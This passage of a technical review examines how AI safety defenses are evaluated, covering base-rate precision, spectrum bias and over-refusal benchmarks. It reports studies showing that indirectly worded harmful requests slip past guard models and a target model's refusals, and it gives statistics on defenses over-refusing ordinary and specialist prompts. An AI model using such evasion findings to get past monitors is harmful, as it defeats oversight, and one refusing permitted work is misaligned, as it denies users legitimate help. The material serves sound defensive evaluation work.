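Changing only the labeling method changes the measured rate of toxic messages in Zhao and colleagues' data by a factor of almost three. They checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, which suggests that the higher rate is closer to the truth. Automatic labeling can also greatly underestimate the rate. On the human-labeled messages from Lin and colleagues, OpenAI's tool had a sensitivity of 11.7% and a precision of 84.3%. At those rates, it would have flagged about 1% of messages in a collection where people found 7.1% toxic. *LMSYS-Chat-1M*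 warns that its 5% figure is probably an underestimate for this reason.

The human labels are better evidence, but they are also imperfect. To save work, Lin and colleagues treated messages with very low scores from another automatic tool as harmless without reading them all. In a trial, this shortcut missed one of 48 toxic messages.

A more serious problem is that toxicity is not the target condition of most refusal-based defenses. When Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's tool to flag user messages, 88.5% of the flagged messages were flagged for sexual content. The tool flagged only about 0.7% of all user messages solely for other reasons, such as violence or harassment. A toxicity classifier would also probably miss a polite request for help with a pathogen, because the request contains no toxic language. Lin and colleagues separately labeled attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic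 content, and found them in 1.75% of messages.

The people in these collections also differ from ordinary users. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the *LMSYS-Chat-1M* conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probing and comparing models send more adversarial and explicit prompts early on. People who share their conversations publicly probably leave out the most incriminating ones. A few heavy users can also shift the rate. Zhao and colleagues found 3,903 copies of one jailbreak prompt for erotic content, from only 211 users.

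Prevalence also varies by service and topic. Yan and colleagues used the same moderation tool on each service and found rates from 1.3% of user messages on Perplexity, a search-oriented chatbot, to 4.0% on Grok. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) classed 31 of 450 prompts about security and privacy as harmful or offensive (6.9%, 95% interval about 4.9% to 9.6%). That rate applies only to conversations on that topic.

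Companies can see their real traffic, but the figures they publish usually measure something other than harmful requests. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, and 0.07% of users active in a given week, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are people who may need help, not people making harmful requests. The unit matters, since the rate for users is seven times the rate for messages. OpenAI also acknowledges that rare categories are hard to measure. A reviewer who read 10,000 random messages would expect to find one such case.

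For the defense in the first table, the positive predictive value is 88% at a prevalence of 7.1% and 40% at 0.7%. Requests for serious help with weapons are surely much rarer than toxic messages in general, but none of these sources measures their prevalence. If it is 0.01% or lower, fewer than one refusal in 100 would be correct.

### What a production flag rate shows

Companies more often publish a flag rate, the share of all traffic that a classifier flags. It combines correct and mistaken flags:

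flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate.

The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million. Even if every flag was a mistake, the false positive rate was at most 0.05% / (1 − prevalence), which is about 0.05% when harmful requests are rare. This is good evidence that the system seldom interrupts harmless users, but the flag rate doesn't show what share of the flags were correct or how many harmful requests got through. All four hypothetical systems below have a flag rate of 0.05%.

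| Hypothetical system | Harmful requests per million | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most harm, few false alarms | 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% | 95% |
| Misses most harm, few false alarms | 10,000 | 475 | 25 | 4.75% | 95% |
| Catches most harm, mostly false alarms | 10 | 9 | 491 | 90% | 1.8% |
| Misses most harm, mostly false alarms | 10 | 1 | 499 | 10% | 0.2% |

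An operator can calculate an upper limit on sensitivity from the flag rate only if they know the prevalence of harmful requests. If 1% of requests were harmful, for example, a system that flagged 0.05% of all requests could catch at most 5% of the harmful ones.

An operator can measure precision fairly cheaply by having people label a random sample of the flagged requests. Two hundred labels would easily distinguish a precision of 95% from one of 1.8%. But those labels can't show whether the system catches 95% of harmful requests or only 4.75%, because it could produce the same 500 flags in either case. Reviewers also have to read unflagged requests to estimate the share it catches.

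Flag rates also depend on whether they are measured per session or per request. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This means that at most roughly 5% of harmless sessions were interrupted. The rate per request could be much lower. If every session contained 20 requests and flags were independent, a session rate of 5% would correspond to a request rate of about 0.26%.

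A change in the flag rate can sometimes be more informative than the rate itself. For example, biology fallbacks dropped 85% after Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules. If the new classifier still catches everything the old one was right to catch, at least 85% of the old fallbacks were false positives under the new rules, and the old classifier's precision was at most 15%. This is an inference from the published drop, and some of the lost fallbacks may have been correct.

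### Stating precision at a declared base rate

Two 2026 papers propose that evaluators choose a prevalence, state it, and calculate the precision that a system would have there. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors that read the first steps of an AI agent's plan and predict whether it will end in an unethical act. It calls the measure Precision@π, where π is the declared prevalence:

Precision@π = (π × sensitivity) / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)).

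This is the formula for positive predictive value, with a stated prevalence instead of the benchmark's. The paper sets this prevalence, π, at 8%. At that rate, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value of only 44%.

| Model used as monitor | Unethical plans missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 27% | 89% |
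| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 90% |
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% |

The ranking of models depends on the measure used. Gemma had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on the balanced benchmark (0.839 against 0.815), but about two-thirds of Gemma's alarms would be false at a prevalence of 8%. The paper counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven models assessed this way met both conditions.

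The 8% prevalence is the weak point because it describes toxic messages from people, while the benchmark tests misconduct by AI agents. The figure comes from work by Lin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges the mismatch and uses the figure as the closest available proxy. If agents misbehave much less often, precision would be far lower. A monitor with 89% precision at 8% prevalence would have about 49% at 1% and 9% at 0.1%. GPT-5.4's perfect score is also uncertain, because a monitor that raised no false alarms on 1,000 ethical plans could still have a false positive rate of 0.3%. With that rate and GPT-5.4's sensitivity, precision at 0.1% prevalence would be about 19%.

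Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, recommend a range of prevalences instead. They are concerned with defenses against impersonation, such as a fake executive on a video call who asks for an urgent transfer. In place of sensitivity they use the attack prevention rate, the share of attacks that fail before the target complies. In place of specificity they use the benign pass-through rate, the share of legitimate interactions that proceed without unnecessary intervention. Their formula is then

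precision = (π × attack prevention rate) / (π × attack prevention rate + (1 − π) × (1 − benign pass-through rate)).

For a hypothetical defense that prevents 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions through, precision is 47.6% at a prevalence of 1%, 8.3% at 0.1% and 0.9% at 0.01%. Increasing the pass-through rate to 99.9% raises precision at 0.1% prevalence to 47.4%. Ho and colleagues did not test a real defense, so these numbers only illustrate the method.

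Ho and colleagues substitute attack prevention for sensitivity, which works only under their simplifying assumption that the defense intervened in every attack that failed and in no others. In practice, some targets would have refused the request anyway, and counting those attacks as correct interventions inflates precision. The researchers recognize this problem and recommend comparing prevention rates with and without the defense, but their precision formula doesn't include that comparison.

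The false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that are refused, should be measured on ordinary traffic. Benchmarks often use deliberately difficult harmless requests, and a false positive rate from those would make precision in deployment look too low. Calculating precision at a stated prevalence of harmful requests corrects for how many requests are harmless, but not for how difficult they are.

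Reporting precision over a range of prevalences is more honest than reporting it at a single value, because nobody knows the prevalence of harmful requests well. This requires no extra testing, since a reader who has the sensitivity and false positive rate can calculate precision at any prevalence. A reader who has only the precision from a balanced test can convert it using the likelihood ratio, but the result will be very imprecise if the test produced few false positives.

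### When low precision is acceptable

A defense can be worth using even if most of its refusals are mistakes. Suppose a miss is *k* times as bad as a false refusal. Refusing a group of requests does more good than harm if the share of harmful ones in the group is greater than

1 / (1 + *k*).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, this threshold is about 0.1%, and a precision of 8.7% is far above it. The case for accepting false positives is even stronger for catastrophic misuse, which is why Anthropic accepted so many in biology when it launched Fable 5.

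The argument shows that refusing the whole group is better than answering all of it, but it doesn't justify every refusal. Requests that score just above the classifier's threshold are less likely to be harmful than the average refused request. With an overall precision of 8.7%, the refused group could include thousands of borderline requests that have almost no chance of being harmful, and the operator could answer those at little risk.

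How many false alarms are acceptable also depends on what happens after a flag. Ho and colleagues suggest that more false alarms can be justified when a flag leads to a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. They add that checking only high-value decisions raises the prevalence among the cases checked, which raises precision. Falling back to a weaker model likewise inconveniences a harmless user less than a refusal does.

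In staged screening, low precision at the first stage may not affect users. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and a fast classifier flags 99% of them and 5% of the harmless ones. It passes on 990 harmful and 49,950 harmless requests, so its precision is 1.9%. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then confirms 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. The system refuses about 940 harmful and 500 harmless requests, so its final precision is 65%. The first classifier's mistakes mostly add computing time. However, if the two classifiers shared errors and the second wrongly confirmed 10% of the harmless requests it received instead of 1%, the final precision would be only 16%.

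*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses a related design with two thresholds. The probe decides clear cases alone, and requests with scores between the thresholds go to a language model that takes more compute to run. Widening the gap between the thresholds sends more requests to the language model and so uses more compute. In the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues, the second stage averages the probe's score with that of a small classifier, so the first stage's evidence still affects the final decision.

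Low precision is much harder to defend when a flag leads to a penalty. Pollanen studied tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offense before trial, where a "high-risk" label can contribute to a decision to keep someone in jail. Existing tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. At a base rate of 3%, only about 6% to 16% of the people labeled high-risk would be arrested for violence. Suspending a user's account is less serious than detention, but it also treats a flag as a finding about a person. Waiting for several flags before suspending someone helps only if the mistakes are independent, and a virologist whose ordinary work resembles misuse could trigger the same false alarm every day.

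## How the choice of harmful test requests changes measured sensitivity

Calculating precision at a different prevalence assumes that a defense's sensitivity stays the same, which is true only if real traffic contains the same mix of harmful requests as the test set. Suppose a defense catches 95% of crude requests and 40% of subtle ones. If 91% of the harmful requests in the test set are crude, its measured sensitivity is 90%. If only 20% of the harmful requests in real traffic are crude, its sensitivity there is 51%. Medical researchers use the term spectrum bias for the error that arises when the mix of cases in a test set differs from the mix in actual use.

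Spectrum bias is easily confused with the effects of prevalence, sampling error and contamination. Prevalence is the share of requests that are harmful, whereas spectrum is the mix of different kinds of harmful requests. A larger test set reduces sampling error but not spectrum bias, so testing 100,000 crude requests would still measure sensitivity only to crude requests. Contamination occurs when test prompts appear in a model's training data. Replacing them with new prompts of the same kinds removes the effect of contamination but leaves spectrum bias in place, because the mix hasn't changed.

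### Obvious cases and healthy controls

In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why many medical tests had proved worthless after a promising start. They argued in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* that a study needs a broad range of patients, both with and without the disease. A test rarely misses a case when everyone with the disease is severely ill, so a negative result seems to rule the disease out. It also raises few false alarms when everyone without the disease is in perfect health, so a positive result seems to rule the disease in. Their examples of tests that had disappointed doctors were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for bowel cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection.

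The study design most prone to this error recruits people with confirmed disease from one source and people without it from another. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, call it a case-control or "two-gate" design. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* says it tends to recruit "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy".

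Researchers measure the resulting inflation with the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both kinds of accuracy in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)].

In a 1999 review of 184 studies, Lijmer and colleagues found that case-control designs inflated the odds ratio about threefold (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5), a result *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* also discusses. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. Tripling that gives 48, the odds ratio of a test with about 87% sensitivity and 87% specificity.

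Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis on 487 other studies. Those that compared severe cases with healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as those that recruited an ordinary group of patients. However, only five studies used that design, and the 95% interval is 0.6 to 37.3, so the estimate is compatible with no inflation. The effect was large for a test of bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Studies with other case-control designs had odds ratios 1.1 times as high as those that recruited an ordinary group (0.4 to 3.4). Choosing extreme cases may therefore inflate odds ratios more than recruiting the two groups separately does, but the intervals are too wide to be sure.

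Less drastic selection, such as not enrolling patients consecutively, was also associated with odds ratios 1.5 times as high (1.0 to 2.1), perhaps because researchers left out complicated cases. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found that such effects are generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity.

Even a well-designed study can give an average that fits few patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* gives the example of an exercise test for heart disease. The test's positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 among patients with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 among those with higher pressure.

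Accuracy also varies with prevalence, although the definitions of sensitivity and specificity don't involve it. Leeflang and colleagues (2013) found a significant association in about a third of the 23 meta-analyses they examined, with differences of up to 40 percentage points. Specificity tended to fall as prevalence rose, while sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) drew on far more data, from 6,909 studies, and found a pattern for both. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds of detecting the disease in someone who had it were 1.47 times the odds in the lowest quarter, and the odds of correctly clearing someone without it were 0.47 times as high. If a test had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter, its sensitivity would rise to about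 85% in the highest and its specificity would fall to about 81%.

Prevalence probably doesn't cause these differences itself. Murad and colleagues suggest that it is a proxy for the spectrum of disease, since a specialist clinic sees both more disease and sicker patients than a family doctor. A service that attracts more harmful requests may also attract different ones, either cruder or more sophisticated. Precision calculated at a stated prevalence is therefore only a first approximation unless the evaluator also considers which harmful requests to expect.

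### Safety benchmarks as case-control studies

A common way to test a guard model is to take harmful prompts from a safety benchmark and harmless ones from an unrelated collection of ordinary conversations. This is a two-gate design. The harmful prompts often state their purpose openly, and most of the harmless ones don't involve a dangerous subject. A guard can do well on such a test by recognizing dangerous subjects, even if it can't tell a malicious request from a legitimate one on the same subject.

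*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* describes the same fault in medicine. The people without the disease may come from a different clinical domain, meaning no doctor would have suspected them of having it. The mix of harmless requests affects the false positive rate just as the mix of harmful ones affects sensitivity.

Using two sources is reasonable because harmful requests are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, labeling 100,000 random requests would yield only about 100 harmful ones. Hyde and colleagues chose a two-gate design for a study of hearing screening in schools for the same reason. A nested case-control design is a compromise in which the evaluator labels one defined stream of traffic, keeps all the harmful requests and a random sample of the harmless ones, and records the sampling fraction. Both groups then come from the population the defense will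 be used on, but finding the harmful requests still takes a lot of labeling.

### The same requests in different words

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, September 2026) measured how much sensitivity changes when only the wording of the harmful requests changes. The study started with 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. A language model wrote further versions so that each request had indirect, direct and blunt forms with the same aim. Two people checked a sample of 100 and agreed that the aim was unchanged in 97% and 100% of cases.

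Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 86% of those, two automatic graders both rated an answer harmful when compared with the original request, so in those cases the softer wording had not made the request harmless.

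Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four were guard models that read the text. The other three, two trained probes and Latent Guard, used Gemma's activations. Latent Guard compares a request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. Each monitor had a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat. The table gives the share of requests flagged, and the last three columns cover indirect requests only.

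| Monitor | Blunt | Indirect | Indirect, refused by Gemma | Indirect, answered by Gemma | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 0.86 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 0.91 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 71% | 22% | 0.92 |
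| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 66% | 24% | 0.83 |

An evaluator could report a sensitivity of 94% or 15% for Llama Guard 3, at the same threshold and for the same 647 harmful aims, depending only on how the requests were worded. The wording in existing benchmarks biases the result toward the higher figure. Of the 647 original prompts, 335 were blunt, 298 were direct and only 14 were indirect.

The area under the curve can stay high even when a monitor misses many harmful requests. For most monitors, it was at least 0.85 even on indirect requests, although many of those requests scored too low to pass the 1% threshold.

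At all three levels of explicitness, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. On indirect requests, the ratio of these two shares ranged from 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard to 6.4 for Llama Guard 3. This overlap limits how much protection a monitor adds. Llama Guard 3 flags 94% of the blunt requests, but Gemma already refuses 98% of them. Gemma alone refuses 47% of the indirect requests. Adding Llama Guard 3 would raise the share stopped to about 50%, and adding gpt-oss-safeguard would raise it to about 76%.

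Loosening the thresholds narrowed the difference but didn't remove it. With 10% false positives allowed, the four text guards still missed more than a third of the 344 requests on average, although WildGuard missed only 39.

The comparison between refused and answered requests is weakened because the two groups contain different requests. Gemma might have answered the milder ones, which a monitor could reasonably score lower. Karne checked this by dividing the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. With the four text guards pooled, the ratio was above one in every category, from 1.13 to 1.88. With a different target model, Qwen3-32B, the guards' ratios on indirect requests ranged from 3.4 down to 1.0 for gpt-oss-safeguard, where the difference almost disappeared.

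The comparison between wordings is stronger because each request serves as its own control, but it has limits. The indirect versions were the longest, with a median of 46 tokens against 32 for the blunt ones, so length may account for part of the effect. The two human checkers reproduced the full order of explicitness for only 38% and 33% of requests, mostly because they confused direct with blunt, so small differences between those two levels mean little. Karne also dropped 67 requests, including 29 that the rewriting model refused to rewrite. Most of those 29 were biological, so the results provide little evidence about biological misuse, one of the most serious kinds. A language model wrote nearly all the indirect versions, which may not resemble what real users send.

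An experiment on Qwen3Guard's activations suggests why wording has such a large effect. Karne calculated the average difference between the guard's activations on blunt and indirect requests, then added it to the activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered. This raised the share flagged from 26% to 100% without changing the text. Random changes of the same size had no effect. A difference calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so the guard appears to treat blunt wording itself as a sign of harm. The experiment covered only one guard and one kind of intervention.

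### Adding monitors and retraining them

Using two monitors together helped very little. With each at its own 1% threshold, the best pair reduced the number of missed requests from 153 to 108 of the 344. But the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed only 116 at that rate. Karne also tested pairs held to 1% false positives in total. When a request was flagged if either monitor flagged it, no pair beat the best single monitor, and the best pair missed 163. Averaging the two monitors' scores worked better for one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133. All seven monitors together missed 184.

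Karne attributes this to a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss the same requests more often than independent errors would predict. But the false positive budget seems to matter more. To keep a pair's combined false positives within 1%, both monitors need stricter thresholds. At those thresholds, the best pair would still have missed 149 requests even if its errors were fully independent, compared with 153 for one monitor. The shared weakness shows mainly in how poorly all seven monitors did individually on these 344 requests.

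Retraining worked much better. Karne trained versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested them on the other 197, again setting thresholds to give 1% false positives on ordinary prompts. The table shows the share of requests each version flagged. The first column of results covers the 105 indirect test requests that Gemma answered. The harmless requests with alarming words come from XSTest, and the last column averages 24 sets of harmful prompts from other sources.

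| Added training data | Indirect requests that Gemma answered | Harmless requests in indirect wording | Harmless requests with alarming words | Other harmful benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
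| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

The second and third versions also trained on ordinary harmless prompts. When only the harmful requests appeared in indirect wording, the guard learned to treat indirect wording as harmful and flagged 16% of harmless requests written that way. Training it on harmless requests at all three levels largely fixed this. But even the last version still flags 12 times as many harmless requests with alarming words as the original guard did.

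To reduce those false positives, Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, from the OR-Bench benchmark, to the training data for the fourth version. False positives on alarming words fell by only about one point, while sensitivity on the other benchmarks dropped from 55% back to 44%. The added prompts are worded indirectly, so the guard apparently learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. The spectrum of the training data thus causes errors much like those caused by the spectrum of a test set. If a style of wording appears under only one label, a guard can learn to classify prompts by that style instead of by whether they are harmful.

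### Public prompts and new prompts

A guard can also do well on a benchmark because its training data included the prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. All nine guards with separately listed results were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests such contamination as one explanation but acknowledges the data can't prove it.

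Part of the drop occurs because few of the new prompts are harmless. Accuracy is the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that a guard classifies correctly. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything gets nearly all the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy is lower on the new prompts even if it catches harmful ones just as often.

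We can estimate each guard's sensitivity from Young's overall figures, but only as a range, because Young doesn't report how many of the ten new harmless prompts each guard classified correctly.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Sensitivity, public | Sensitivity, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% to 91% | 29% to 36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% to 85% | 37% to 45% |
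| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32% to 34% | 24% to 32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49% to 51% | 46% to 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21% to 22% | 19% to 27% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its sensitivity was about the same on both sets of prompts. For Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, sensitivity fell nearly as much as accuracy. Young estimates a margin of error of 8.2 points for the 145 new prompts, which is far too small to explain a fall of more than 50 points.

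That fall could come from contamination or from spectrum, because the new prompts differ from the public ones in both respects. The guards had not seen them, and most place the harmful aim in a plausible professional setting instead of stating it openly. Young also wrote them with particular weaknesses in mind, so they may be harder than typical harmful traffic. Some would be ordinary questions if an honest user asked them, so another policy could label them differently, even though the annotators agreed closely on the labels (kappa 0.89).

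Karne and Young both tested Qwen3Guard. Of Karne's 647 blunt requests, 335 were original benchmark prompts and 312 were newly written versions. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the 647, so even if all its misses were among the new versions, it flagged about 97% of those. Yet it flagged only 40% of the requests in indirect form. Memorized prompts can't explain that drop, because Qwen3Guard also flagged nearly all the new versions when they were blunt. A change of wording alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one Young found. Wording may not fully explain Young's result, though, because Young used different prompts and relied on the guards' own verdicts instead of a 1% threshold.

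An evaluator could separate the two causes directly by writing some new prompts in the style of the public benchmark and others in a different style. If sensitivity were lower on the new prompts in the benchmark's style than on the public ones, that would suggest contamination. If it were lower still on the prompts in a different style, that further drop would suggest a spectrum effect.

Young proposes choosing a guard mainly by how well it generalizes, measured by the gap between its results on public and new prompts. A small gap is not enough, though, because a guard that classified prompts at random would have no gap. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B had the smallest gaps, but they correctly classified 50% and 58% of all harmful prompts and only 66% and 64% of harmless ones. Their harm gaps (sensitivity minus the false positive rate) are 16 and 22 points.

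### Reporting and weighting strata

Spectrum bias is easier to correct when evaluators divide the harmful requests into strata, or groups of similar requests, and report sensitivity for each. Murad and colleagues recommend this for medical tests whenever the spectrum of disease varies widely. Readers can then weight the strata by their expected shares of harmful traffic:

expected sensitivity = w₁ × Se₁ + w₂ × Se₂ + w₃ × Se₃,

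where the weights w add up to one and each Se is the sensitivity in one stratum.

The next table applies this to two of the guards in Karne's study. The benchmark shares come from the 647 original prompts, and the traffic shares are hypothetical.

| Wording | Share of benchmark | Share of harmful traffic | Llama Guard 3 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 52% | 20% | 94% | 76% |
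| Direct | 46% | 30% | 77% | 74% |
| Indirect | 2% | 50% | 15% | 59% |
| **Sensitivity with the benchmark's mix** | | | **84%** | **75%** |
| **Sensitivity with the traffic's mix** | | | **49%** | **67%** |

For Llama Guard 3, the last figure is 0.20 × 0.94 + 0.30 × 0.77 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.49. It is the better guard on the benchmark but clearly the worse one in this traffic. If blunt and direct requests keep their relative proportions from the benchmark, the ranking reverses once indirect requests make up more than about 20% of the harmful traffic. An operator who doesn't know the exact mix may still know whether the indirect share is above or below 20%.

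The weights are hard to estimate. An operator who looks only at flagged requests will underestimate the share of harmful traffic in strata that the guard often misses. In the example, indirect requests are half of the harmful traffic but only 15% of the harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 flags. Weighting by the flagged mix would put its sensitivity at 74% instead of 49%. The operator can recover the true mix by dividing the number of flagged harmful requests in each stratum by the guard's sensitivity there, but this fails if the guard catches almost nothing in a stratum. A random sample that includes unflagged requests avoids the problem. Without one, evaluators can report sensitivity under several plausible mixes.

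Each stratum also needs enough test requests. If a guard caught two of the benchmark's 14 indirect prompts, the 95% interval for that stratum would run from about 4% to 40%. If the stratum carried half the weight, this uncertainty alone would leave an 18-point range in overall sensitivity. Evaluators should therefore choose the number of requests in each stratum separately from its weight, and test many from any stratum that is common in real traffic, even if it is rare in existing benchmarks. Dividing requests by topic and language as well as wording would make the strata more informative, but it would quickly leave too few requests in each.

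For a guard placed in front of a model, the table should also show sensitivity on the requests that the model would answer. Counting only these requests lowers Llama Guard 3's sensitivity in the indirect stratum from 15% to 4% and gpt-oss-safeguard's from 59% to 55%. Karne estimates that identifying them takes a few thousand sampled responses and a judge.

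## Measuring what a defense costs harmless requests

The spectrum of harmless requests also affects the over-refusal rate. One of Anthropic's classifiers added refusals to 0.38% of ordinary conversations but blocked 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions. An over-refusal rate therefore means little unless the evaluator describes the requests used to measure it. A defense can also make answers worse without refusing any requests.

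### Four kinds of evidence

Ordinary traffic, a random sample of the requests a service receives, shows how often the defense interrupts the average user and gives the false positive rate needed to estimate precision in use. But the average can hide a high refusal rate in a small group. If toxicologists send 0.1% of requests and the defense refuses every one, the overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Traffic also excludes people who have stopped asking because they expect a refusal, so the measured rate can fall as the worst-affected users leave.

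A second kind of evidence comes from prompts that contain alarming words or subjects but ask for nothing the policy forbids. These harmless prompts can show that a defense reacts to vocabulary instead of meaning, especially when the evaluator pairs them with harmful prompts that use the same words. The refusal rate on them doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use.

Specialist work near the policy boundary consists of permitted requests from people such as virologists, chemists and security testers. Testing a defense on these requests shows whether the system remains usable for people whose jobs bring them closest to the forbidden material. The requests are expensive to produce because experts have to write and label them, and the labels depend on exactly what the policy permits.

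Benign-task evidence measures how well the defended system still does permitted work, for example how many math problems it solves with and without the defense. It captures losses that a count of refusals can miss, such as vague answers, weaker answers from a fallback model, or the correct diagnoses lost under the cautious prompt in Afrasyab's study. However, a lower score doesn't show what caused the loss, and benchmark questions can be so tidy that they never trigger the defense.

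### XSTest and OR-Bench

Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest in 2023, when chat models often refused innocent questions that contained a violent word. They wrote 250 safe prompts by hand in ten categories, such as figurative language and words with two meanings. One asks how to stab a balloon to make it pop. They also wrote 200 contrasting unsafe prompts, so that a model that answers everything cannot get a perfect score. In the original study, Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the safe prompts outright.

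OR-Bench followed in 2024, with prompts written by language models instead of by hand. Justin Cui and colleagues had a model write harmful prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones that still sounded harmful. Other models then removed any that they classified as unsafe. This produced about 80,000 prompts, including a "hard" subset of more than 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Because the hard subset was selected for refusals, the refusal rate measured on it is high by design and doesn't estimate everyday over-refusal.

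The two benchmarks have opposite weaknesses, according to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. XSTest is unambiguous but small, and its prompts are short, repetitive and only in English. OR-Bench is large, but many of its prompts are ambiguous. One is a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. Attackers often claim innocent purposes like this, and a developer's policy might reasonably forbid an answer. The benchmark would then count a refusal that follows the policy as a mistake. Beyer and colleagues suggest extending XSTest or using part of another dataset, CoCoNot, which has 1,306 similar prompts.

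Researchers now use XSTest mainly as a quick check for large changes in over-refusal, since it is too small to establish a very low over-refusal rate. Developers also use OR-Bench to build defenses. Karne trained a guard on some OR-Bench prompts, and Anthropic used the benchmark to set the thresholds of its first Constitutional Classifiers. Both uses are sensible, but they mean that OR-Bench can't serve as an independent test of those defenses.

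### Defenses that pass one test and fail another

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (July 2026) is one of the few studies to measure both over-refusal and task performance for the same defenses. It applied 11 defenses to six small open models. To measure over-refusal, it used ordinary prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations with volunteers, and dangerous-looking prompts from XSTest. The tasks included grade-school math problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions on health and law from MMLU-Pro.

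The table gives results for one of the models, Qwen2-7B. PPL blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It is meant to catch the gibberish that some automated attacks add to a prompt. PriorityGoal adds a safety instruction, Self-Defend makes the model examine the request before it answers, and Llama Guard checks the answer.

| Defense | Ordinary prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe XSTest prompts accepted | Math accuracy | Health accuracy | Law accuracy |
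|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 80% | 49% | 31% |
| PPL | 43.3% | 18.4% | 14.0% | 80% | 49% | 31% |
| Llama Guard | 3.2% | 8.4% | 14.0% | 80% | 15% | 10% |
| PriorityGoal | 1.2% | 5.6% | 18.6% | 2% | 7% | 9% |
| Self-Defend | 36.6% | 52.4% | 0.5% | 50% | 11% | 27% |

An evaluator who looked only at refusals would choose PriorityGoal, which refused fewer harmless prompts than the undefended model but reduced math accuracy from 80% to 2% and let through more unsafe prompts. If task accuracy were the only measure, the choice would be PPL, which did not reduce accuracy on these three tasks but refused more than four in ten ordinary prompts.

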